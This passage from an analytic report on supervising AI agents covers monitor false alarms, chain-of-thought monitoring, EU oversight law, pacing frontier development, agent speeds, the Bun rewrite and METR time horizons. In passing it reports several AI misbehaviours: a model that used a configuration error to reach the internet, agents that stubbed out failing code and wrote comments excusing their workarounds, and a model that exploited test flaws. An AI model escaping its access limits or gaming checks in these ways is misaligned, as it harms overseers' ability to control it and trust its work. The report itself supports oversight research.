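Even when a monitor covers everything, somebody has to review its flags. Suppose that one in 100,000 of the firm's steps is seriously wrong, and that the monitor catches 95% of those but also flags one in 200 of the harmless steps. The 200 agents then make a serious error about once every eight hours, and the reviewers have to go through more than 500 false alarms for each one the monitor catches. Security analysts already face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and according to Srikumar and Nguyen, 71% of those in security operations centres suffer from burnout. Agents' mistakes can be harder to judge than a suspicious login. When a bank's agent turns a customer away, the reviewer must decide whether the decision was defensible or discriminatory, which requires knowledge of banking and the law.

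The firm can reduce false alarms by making the monitor less sensitive, but it will miss more real problems. A better monitor could reduce both. If false alarms fell tenfold, the same reviewers could handle flags from ten times as many agents. Tenfold growth is 3.3 doublings, which would take about 13 months if the load doubled every four months. AI monitors could therefore extend useful human supervision considerably, provided they improve as quickly as companies add agents.

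A monitor works better when it can read the agent's reasoning. If an agent writes down a plan before acting, a monitor can flag the plan while there is still time to stop it, whereas a monitor that sees only actions may not learn of a problem until the damage has started. For this reason, the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* calls for monitoring agents' chains of thought, as Srikumar and Nguyen note. However, OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, was harder to monitor. If reasoning became less readable, human reviewers would need longer for each flag and AI monitors would become less reliable. A company might not notice the change in its monitor, because missed problems raise no alerts.

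### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, which include some agents, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and interpret and override its output. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar.

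The article doesn't mention checking each step, and it requires these abilities only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". A provider could therefore argue that strict limits, reliable alerts and a working stop button are enough. That argument would be reasonable for an agent whose mistakes people can correct, but much weaker for one that can do irreversible harm before anyone has read the alert.

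*Regulating AI Agents* doubts that fast agents can meet these requirements in practice. The paper calls it naive to assume that people can make sense of an agent's behaviour as it happens, or that they can always halt the agent and reverse what it has done. An automatic shutdown needs a trigger specified in advance, and undoing an agent's work requires a safe state to return to. The paper also argues that the division of duties leaves a gap. The company that builds a high-risk system must design the means of oversight. The company that uses the system must assign competent people, follow the instructions, watch how the system operates and suspend it if serious risks appear, but it has no clear duty to put complicated oversight measures in place.

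*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reaches the harshest conclusion, that a high-risk agent cannot currently comply if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. It also notes that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically about agents.

The duty covers only high-risk uses, such as recruitment and decisions about credit. Under Nannini and colleagues' classification, an agent that screens job applicants is high-risk but a coding agent normally isn't, even though software companies are among the likeliest to run more agents than they can review. The EU has also postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Some forecasters expect AI to take over most coding before then, so people may stop following many agents' steps before the duty takes effect.

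Some lawyers want the law to work at the agents' speed. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a registry that ties every agent to a legally responsible person or organisation. Software would check each action against machine-readable legal rules as the agent took it, and the responsible person could withdraw the agent's authority. Like the automatic checks on brokers' orders, this is difficult to apply to open-ended work, because somebody has to write rules that fit. The paper acknowledges that drafting is a limit and that the design still needs testing.

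American courts may settle some of these questions sooner. Blycha and colleagues note that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that the company endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. A ruling could help establish how much monitoring a developer owes the public. It would concern the kind of internal testing in which the best-documented failures occurred.

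### Pace as a decision

Supervisors would have more time to adapt if agents improved more slowly. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories warn that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, because no company or country wants to slow down alone. They don't yet ask anyone to slow down.

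Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls for slower improvement in what models can do, so that work on preventing risks can keep up. His plan has three steps, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out:

- AI companies give independent evaluators permanent access, much like that of employees
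- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress
- democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones

Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster, if companies used the time well. At the fast rate of one doubling every four months, the review load would grow eightfold in a year. Stopping that growth for a year would help reviewers as much as having eight times as many of them.

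No company has paused for anything like a year. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October. Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no incident prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on making models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days.

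The AI Futures Project has modelled how much time the Anthropic measures and the proposed law would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median estimates:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after each new model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
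| 60- to 90-day wait after each new model | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week delay to pretraining, by contrast, puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days in the model, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. These estimates are very uncertain and assume that the company applies the waits to every new AI model throughout the period. They concern what AI can do, not how well people can monitor it. But they show why a repeated wait matters more than a single pause, since each new generation arrives later and the delays add up.

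A single pause postpones the end of the interval by no more than its own length, so an 11-day pause adds at most 11 days if the load then goes back to doubling every four months. The gain is smaller if customers keep adding agents during the pause, since a company that stops training a new model can still sell the old ones. To extend the interval further, a company has to use the pause to change how it supervises agents or what they can access.

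Both companies did some of this. OpenAI blocked internet access for its training and repaired the flaws its agents had found, so fewer of the agents' steps can now do harm outside the company. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to work on safety, security and monitoring, and is moving over 100 more people, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). If their work doubled the number of agents each reviewer could supervise, reviewers could keep up for another four months at the fast rate, far longer than the delay.

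Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run or will see the day it starts. The company decides for itself when its safety work is good enough. It also kept releasing products, including new versions of two of its models on 9 November. The article accepts that Anthropic probably delayed something, because its stock market prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risks. Anthropic has begun working with some embedded evaluators, who could settle such doubts in future.

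### The competitive objection

The usual objection to slowing down is that a careful company falls behind a less careful one. Amodei estimates that the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, also cite the pursuit of profit and President Trump's opposition as obstacles. Companies that agreed among themselves to slow down might also break competition law.

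David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, also objects that Amodei's proposals are "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use rules to keep out smaller competitors who can't afford to follow them. The economist Alex Tabarrok disagrees. *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a longer Chinese version of UA.News' article, summarises his reply that real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas the public is watching this debate and is wary of the industry. Amodei wants the rules to cover only companies at or near the frontier, but he hasn't said where the line would be, so small companies can't yet tell whether the rules would apply to them.

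Amodei's main answer to the competitive objection is that a law would bind every American company at once. He still rejects a complete stop in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei thinks America has room to take reasonable precautions because it is ahead and has other ways to hold China back, such as tighter controls on chip exports.

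Lifland thinks this isn't enough. He thinks it will take many years of slower progress to make the risks very small, and that a lead of less than a year over China doesn't allow enough time. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. If he is right about how long the safety work will take, a national law would help a little, but only an agreement that included China could slow progress for long enough.

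The objection is strong against a company that acts alone, but much weaker against the companies that use agents. A bank doesn't need its rivals' consent to run 20 agents instead of 200, or to make them wait for approval before moving money. It gives up some output, but a serious mistake could cost it more than the lost output.

Governments have so far done little to change the pace of development. The leading American companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. On 30 November, the day Amodei's second essay came out, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. Under their proposal, a company would have to prove that its safeguards work before moving to the next capability level, and the first test would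 be whether people can see and understand what the model is doing.

This would tie the pace of development directly to monitoring. OpenAI suggests using how well a model predicts the next piece of text as a rough measure of its intelligence. Pachocki admits that laboratories calculate this differently, which makes comparisons difficult. The proposal also doesn't specify what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Even if everyone obeyed them, a limit on each model's capability wouldn't stop a customer from running ten times as many copies.

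## How fast agents work, and in what numbers

METR estimates that agents are typically several times faster than people when given the same tasks. Much of the time they save comes from taking fewer actions, and METR says many agents also write code much faster than human engineers. It gives no exact times because they vary greatly with the company that serves the model and the software around it.

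The estimate may overstate the agents' speed advantage. It covers only tasks they complete, so it leaves out the time they lose on failures. The people in the comparison also start with little knowledge of the project, and METR thinks that someone who did equivalent work every day would probably need less time. An agent that is five times as fast as a newcomer might be only twice as fast as an experienced colleague.

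Checking agents' work can take longer than the work itself. When METR evaluates a model, it launches about 1,000 runs, which in theory take roughly a day. The whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks, partly because equipment breaks and several people have to check any runs that look like cheating.

### Output speeds

A model's writing speed is easier to measure. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, includes spot checks of how fast companies were running their leading models. The table compares these speeds with those of a person who reads 250 words a minute and types 40, again counting three words for every four tokens.

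| Model | Date | Tokens per second | Words per minute | Multiple of reading speed | Multiple of typing speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 30–35 | 1,350–1,575 | 5–6 | 34–39 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May 2026 | 40–45 | 1,800–2,025 | 7–8 | 45–51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May 2026 | 50–60 | 2,250–2,700 | 9–11 | 56–68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast version | February 2026 | 100–113 (estimate) | 4,500–5,060 | 18–20 | 113–127 |

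The last row is less certain than the others. Its figure is based on the assumption that the standard version of Opus 4.6 was as fast as Opus 4.7 was in May. Anthropic's announcement, which Willison quotes, describes a version 2.5 times faster than the standard one but gives no speed in tokens.

All the standard speeds are well below the 100 tokens a second that *Compute Forecast* assumed for 2024. They would have to rise four- to eightfold from their May 2026 levels to reach the 230 it projects for early 2027.

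Output speed also excludes the wait between a request and the start of the response. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* defines this separately as the time to first token. An agent makes a new request at every step, so the delay recurs. If a model starts after five seconds and then writes 350 tokens at 35 tokens a second, the step takes 15 seconds, and the effective speed is about 23 tokens a second.

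For long inputs, Willison gives a price of $225 per million output tokens for the fast version, six times the $37.50 for the standard one. A company that can divide its work among several agents therefore has a good reason to add standard-speed copies before it pays for faster ones.

### Amdahl's law

An agent may write 40 times as fast as a person types and still finish only several times sooner. It spends some of its time writing out reasoning that a person would simply think, and some of it waiting for tools. A faster model does nothing to shorten the wait for tools. In 1967 the computer scientist Gene Amdahl pointed out that the part of a job that doesn't get faster limits the speed-up of the whole, and the online article *Amdahl's law for AI agents* applies his observation to AI agents. The law is

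S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Here p is the share of the job's original time spent on the part that gets faster, k is how many times faster that part gets, and S is the speed-up of the whole job.

Suppose an agent needs ten minutes for a task, six for the model's writing and four for its tools. If the model becomes 2.5 times faster, the writing takes 2.4 minutes and the whole task takes 6.4, so the overall speedup, S, is about 1.6. Even if the model wrote instantly, the tools would still take four minutes, so S can't exceed 2.5.

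Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist (not the Dean who wrote *Compute Forecast*), warned about slow tools at an Nvidia conference in 2026. Computer Weekly's *Advancing to the next frontier of AI* (2026) reports his example of a compiler, which turns code into a form a computer can run. Human developers rarely worry about how long a compiler takes to start, but the delay matters much more when an agent is working far faster than they do. The article gives no figure for the time lost, so the split between six and four minutes is only an illustration.

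Dean expects companies to redesign their tools, which would weaken the limit. If the tools in the example ran four times as fast, they would take one minute, and an infinitely fast model would finish the task in a tenth of the time it took before.

At the same event, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said he could see relatively big models running at 10,000 to 20,000 tokens a second. According to Dally, communication causes most of the delay at high speeds, so Nvidia is experimenting with simpler routers that carry half as much data but pass it on sooner. This is a projection from a company that sells the hardware. Even at those speeds, the ten-minute task would take just over four minutes with the original tools.

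Human review can also be the slow part. *Amdahl's law for AI agents* quotes the programmer Armin Ronacher, who starts fewer parallel agents than he used to because there is "only so much my mind can review". Suppose an agent works for 54 minutes and a person then checks the result for six, or 10% of the hour. If the agent becomes ten times faster, the whole job takes 11.4 minutes, and the same check takes up more than half of that. The company then has a much stronger reason to shorten or drop the check.

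### The Bun port

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) is an unusually detailed account of one engineer supervising dozens of agents. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a set of tools for running and packaging JavaScript code. In May 2026 he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust, which automatically rules out many memory errors. He ran about 50 workflows, most of them loops in which some agents wrote or fixed code and others reviewed it, and merged the new version after 11 days. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in presenting the project as a success.

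The merged change added 1,009,272 lines, nearly twice as many as the original had. That is about 91,800 lines a day, so one person would have had to read about 191 a minute for eight hours a day to keep up. The agents did most of the translating early on. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts the first full draft at about two days, a rate of 268,000 original lines a day.

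At five seconds a line, one person would need 175 eight-hour days to read the merged code. Six people on duty around the clock could have kept up on average, but the work came in bursts. In the peak hour for commits (saved batches of changes), the agents made 695 and added 44,000 lines. Reading those lines within the hour would have taken 61 people.

The individual agents were much easier to follow. At the peak, about 64 agents wrote roughly 1,300 lines a minute, an average of 20 each. Some of the 64 were reviewing, so the ones writing code must have averaged more, but a person could probably have skimmed the work of one or two. Sumner first tried the process on three files, then started it on all 1,448. He could no longer read all the work because he ran more agents at once, not because the model got faster.

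Sumner's token counts also suggest that the agents spent much of their time waiting. They produced 690 million output tokens over the 11 days, an average of 726 a second. At 45 tokens a second each, 16 agents writing nonstop could have produced as much. If 64 agents ran throughout, as he writes at one point, each was writing only about a quarter of the time, and even an infinitely fast model would have shortened the run by no more than about a quarter. This estimate is rough, since he doesn't give the model's speed and elsewhere calls 64 the peak. But he describes long waits, such as when one slow search froze the machine's disk for minutes.

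Sumner relied mainly on Bun's existing tests rather than reading every line. The tests run up to 1.4 million individual checks and work whatever language Bun is written in. He merged the new version only after it had passed all of them on every platform, and he made sure that the tests had really run. Two agents also reviewed each change without seeing the author's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. In one case they caught code that looked plausible and compiled, but would have freed the same memory twice.

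Sumner also read a lot of the new code side by side with the original, and for most of the 11 days he watched the workflows for recurring problems. For example, agents began replacing functions that wouldn't compile with empty placeholders, and wrote long comments to excuse their workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and a few hours later the problem had stopped. Watching the workflows worked here because many agents were making the same mistake, but he could easily have missed a mistake that only one of them made once.

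The team knows of 19 things that the rewrite broke, and has fixed them all. One agent had left a temporary number in the code that cut the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Nineteen faults is very few for a million lines, but more may be found. The agents that reviewed the code ran on the same model as those that wrote it, so they may have missed the same kinds of mistakes. Projects without such thorough tests would probably do worse.

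Reading everything the agents wrote, including text that never became part of Bun, would have taken about 34,500 hours. At $150 an hour, that would have cost $5.2 million, more than 30 times the $165,000 that Sumner says the computing cost.

### How many copies the world's chips can run

Even with one agent per employee, a large company's agents can write more than its staff can read. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. Epoch AI estimates that this comes to about 1 million output tokens per employee per day, assuming 25 input tokens for every output token. An agent writing 35 tokens a second produces that much in about eight hours, and the employee would need 50 hours to read it.

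Epoch AI also estimated how many tokens the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips could produce. At the end of 2025 there were about 3.4 million of these chips, which provided roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. The estimate assumes they all serve Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. Epoch AI adjusted its calculation to match 111 test runs of a near-identical model. The table adds the number of copies the chips could run at 35 tokens a second, and the number of people who would have to be on duty to read all the output at 250 words a minute.

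| Input per request | Output tokens per second | Copies | Readers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens (general use) | 20 billion | 570 million | 3.6 billion |
| 25,000 tokens (average coding agent) | 6 billion | 170 million | 1.1 billion |
| 128,000 tokens (long coding session) | 500 million | 14 million | 90 million |

Companies also use these chips to train models, and Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5.5 is significantly larger than Kimi K2.6. The chips could therefore run far fewer copies of the leading models. But even a hundredth of the smallest figure is 140,000 agents, so the supply of chips doesn't keep the number of agents low enough for people to read their output.

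A company that lets its agents build up long histories can run fewer of them at once on the same chips, unless it shortens the histories along the way. The chips produce one-fortieth as many tokens when each request includes 128,000 tokens of input instead of 8,000.

Chip supply also affects how fast the number of agents can grow. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, or doubling about every seven months. Demand seemed to be growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported slower growth in supply, with the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubling every nine months. The two supply figures aren't directly comparable, because the later one counts only new chips.

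Suppose a company has eight times the reviewing capacity it needs, and its review load grows in proportion to its number of agents. If the number of agents grows as fast as demand, reviewers can keep up for about 11 months. If it grows only as fast as supply, they can keep up for about 20 months using the May figure, or 27 using the October one. A chip shortage could therefore roughly double the time before reviewers fall behind.

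However, the shortage may do little to help the companies whose reviewers are furthest behind. One company can outbid another for chips, and Epoch AI expects a shortage to push everyday users towards smaller models while the largest go to the most productive work, such as coding. Models also become more efficient each year, so the same chips can run more agents of a given ability.

### What the speeds mean for the interval

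METR's comparison, Epoch AI's spot checks and Sumner's counts of tokens and lines are measurements. The number of copies the world's chips could run is an estimate. Dally's 10,000 tokens a second and the speeds in *AI 2027* are projections. None of the measurements gives the number of steps an agent takes per hour, which is the figure a reviewer most needs.

The measurements still suggest that extra copies will shorten the interval more than extra speed. In the ten-minute example, an infinitely fast model would let each agent take 2.5 times as many steps an hour. If the load is already doubling every four months, that would end the interval about five months sooner. Going from one agent to 64, the number Sumner ran at his peak, would end it 24 months sooner. Faster tools would increase the five months, but they would have to be many times faster to bring it to 24.

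Speed matters more when a person has to stop an agent in time. Suppose each step takes ten seconds, six for writing and four for a tool. An infinitely fast model would cut that to four seconds. But a reviewer who needs 30 seconds per check already can't finish before the next ten-second step, so a faster model changes little. People can still control such an agent if it waits for approval before the steps that matter. How long they can keep that up depends mostly on how many agents are waiting.

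## How long agents run before a person steps in

An agent that waits for approval cannot get ahead of its reviewer, but users can turn approvals off. How long they then leave the agent alone depends on how much they trust it as well as on what it can do. Anthropic has published detailed figures on this because it can follow whole sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) measures how long each turn lasts, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed for months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat.

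Turns that long are very rare. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a follow-up from June, found that a typical session has about four turns. If long turns occurred at random, about one session in 250 would include a turn above the 99.9th percentile. Long turns probably cluster among a few heavy users, which would make such sessions even rarer.

The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause. Users may also have learned to trust the agent or given it more ambitious tasks. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

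Fewer interventions don't necessarily mean less work for the people supervising. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) warns that an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take longer. If Anthropic's staff spent 64% longer on each intervention in December than in August, intervening less often saved them no time.

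The February study covers one company's product, which people use overwhelmingly for programming. Both studies leave out non-interactive use of Claude Code, which is a substantial share of activity according to the June study, so they probably miss many of the longest runs. Anthropic says Claude once worked largely autonomously for 11 days to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

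### From approving steps to interrupting them

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used the tool around ten times.

People may be abandoning oversight as they get used to an agent. The growth in automatic approval fits this, and so does the lower human involvement in complex tasks among agents that Anthropic's customers build. Claude classified nearly a million of these agents' tool calls (single uses of a tool) and judged that a person was involved in 87% of those on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% of those on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Claude sometimes detected a person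 where there was none, so both figures are upper bounds on the involvement visible in the data. However, customers may also review the work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

Anthropic instead favors the interpretation that experienced users stop approving every action and intervene when something goes wrong. New users rarely need to interrupt because they can refuse an action before it happens. Anthropic therefore opposes rules that would require approval for every action, and thinks regulators should ask whether people can monitor agents and intervene.

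The interruptions are good evidence that experienced users still pay some attention, but weak evidence that they would catch a dangerous action. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input from them. Nobody knows whether they were watching during the 91% of turns they didn't interrupt. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) notes that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, so a user who ignores one agent may be busy with another.

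People who turn approvals off have largely chosen to stop monitoring each step. The amount there is to check may be why. In the June study, which covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, each prompt led to an average of about ten actions and 2,400 words of output, which would take nearly ten minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Experts, who are best able to judge the work, had the most to read, at about 3,200 words per prompt compared with 600 for novices.

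Users in that study still made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. When Claude made most of the planning decisions as well, it took about 16 actions per prompt, twice as many as when the user kept control of the details.

Claude itself causes many of the stops. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This saves people effort, but they then depend partly on the agent to recognise when it needs them.

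Approving only irreversible actions may take fewer reviewers than the earlier example of a firm with 200 agents suggested. That example assumed that one step in 20 was irreversible, but in the February study only 0.8% of tool calls appeared to be. At that rate, the firm would have 96 irreversible actions an hour instead of 600, and would need about three reviewers instead of 20 to approve them. However, Claude judged each call in the study in isolation, so it could have missed harm that builds up over several reversible steps.

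### How far METR's time horizons have risen

METR measures what agents can do when nobody steps in. Its 50% time horizons express the difficulty of a task as the time a skilled human would need to do it. The table shows these horizons for some of the models that METR (2026) re-estimated in January and for two it added later.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
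| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | too long to measure reliably |

The measured growth in time horizons depends on the starting year and the set of tasks. In January METR put the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Those rates multiply horizons by about 3.6, 7 and 17 a year. On METR's older set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The newer set lowered the scores of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, so it shows faster growth between them.

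In March METR corrected a statistical mistake. Its method had favoured curves on which success falls too gradually as tasks get longer. For strong models, this overestimated the task length at which success falls to 50%. The correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, and Opus 4.6's fell from about 14.5 hours to 12. The first five rows of the table predate the correction.

Other reasonable choices would lower the result for Opus 4.6 further. In a post on the correction, METR (2026) found that the horizon was 7 hours 11 minutes when it used only tasks that had never been public. The horizon also fell, to nine hours, when METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed, because occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the whole curve and raise the estimate for long tasks.

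The main problem is a shortage of long tasks. The set had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Cheating has made the measurements even less certain. In June METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited flaws in the tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software. The model's horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as success. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust.

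METR has since turned to longer and more varied tests. In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a version of the NanoGPT speedrun and a test of conceptual reasoning. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gave a broader update on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that take people far longer, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. But METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by models useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Agents may therefore need human judgement on open-ended work long after they can finish well-defined tasks alone.

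### How one forecaster revised her estimate

Cotra's predictions for 2026 show how easily a forecaster can pick the wrong doubling time. On 14 January, when Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon at about five hours, she expected the record to reach 24 hours by the end of the year and gave a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. She started from a rule of thumb of two doublings a year and added a little for recent progress, as she explains in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The table shows where different trends would have led from the same starting point.

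| Trend | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 212 days | 16 hours |
| Cotra's rule of thumb | 6 months | 20 hours |
| Since 2024 | 118 days | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours |

The two most recent trends both pointed to more than 40 hours, a result Cotra had considered unlikely. She concludes that she should probably have relied on the trend over the previous year instead of the previous seven.

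Cotra changed her mind because of Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR's tests included 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours. The new model solved 14 of them at least once and four every time. Cotra now guessed that agents would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026. Getting there from 12 hours in early February takes about three doublings of three and a half months each, which is the 2025 rate. Her new guess therefore assumed that the 2025 rate would continue from a higher starting point, without speeding up further.

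Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a similar revision by another forecaster, who was surprised by Opus 4.5 and again by Opus 4.6. That post concerns software tasks whose results are easy to check, which are also the tasks people can most easily leave to an agent.

Cotra also suggests that horizons could start growing faster, because very long tasks are easier to divide. A team can split a month-long project, whereas one person usually has to debug a failing test alone. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some of them might manage others and keep a project of any size going. She doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project precisely enough that nobody needs an overview might take two months. If it did work, people would have to monitor many agents that depend on one another, which is much harder than following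 one long run.

She gave only a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026. Zvi reports that in November, after reading METR's report on Anthropic, she thought the company had apparently crossed the threshold its safety policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

### Capability and permitted autonomy

Anthropic argues that agents could work more independently than people let them, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". It contrasts Opus 4.5's five-hour horizon with a 99.9th percentile turn of about 42 minutes, but warns that the two aren't directly comparable.

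Accounting for the agents' speed makes the difference much smaller. If an agent works five times as fast as a person, a task at Opus 4.5's horizon takes it just over an hour, and a 45-minute turn could contain work that would take a person nearly four hours. At that speed, the longest turns in Claude Code were already close to the length of task the best model could complete half the time.

Most employers would want better odds than that. In METR's model, the length of task that an agent completes with probability p is

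h(p) = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. For Opus 4.6, METR's figures imply that β is about 0.6 and that the 80% horizon is roughly 70 minutes, compared with 12 hours at 50%. An agent working at five times human speed would finish a 70-minute task in 14 minutes. METR notes that some critical tasks are only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more. At 98%, the formula gives a horizon of about one minute of human work. METR has too little data to support an estimate at such high reliability, but the calculation shows that people can still have good reason to step in early, even when an agent is very capable.

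METR's tasks are also easier to delegate than most work. They come with clear instructions, need no knowledge of a company's earlier decisions and have results that a computer can check. METR later found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer-use tasks, partly because models perceived the screen poorly.

Many people probably ask for small tasks that an agent can finish in 45 seconds, so short turns don't necessarily reflect distrust. Anthropic has stronger evidence that agents can handle more autonomy than people give them. The longest turns grew steadily between model releases, and its own staff intervened less while succeeding more often. This suggests that people can safely delegate somewhat more, but it doesn't show that they could leave today's agents alone for a working day.

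### Extending the trend in long runs

A simple extrapolation suggests that the longest turns will soon last a full working day. From late September to early January, about 3.3 months, the 99.9th percentile grew from 25 minutes to 45. That is a factor of 1.8, or 0.85 doublings, so each doubling took about 3.9 months. Getting from 45 minutes to eight hours, or 480 minutes, would take

T = 3.9 × log2(480/45) ≈ 13 months

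If this trend continued, one turn in a thousand would last more than eight hours by about February 2027. But modest changes to the assumptions move that date by months or years.

| Assumption | Date when the 99.9th percentile reaches eight hours |
|---|---|
| The autumn rate continues from 45 minutes in early January | February 2027 |
| The average rate from late September to mid-February continues from 42 minutes | December 2027 |
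| Turns lengthen by the same six minutes every month | Early 2032 |
| Turns stay at their January peak | Never |

The second row assumes that Anthropic's figure of 42 minutes describes mid-February, when it published the study. Those few extra weeks delay the date by ten months. The third row fits the autumn figures as well as the first, because the figures less than doubled, which is too little growth to distinguish a straight line from an exponential.

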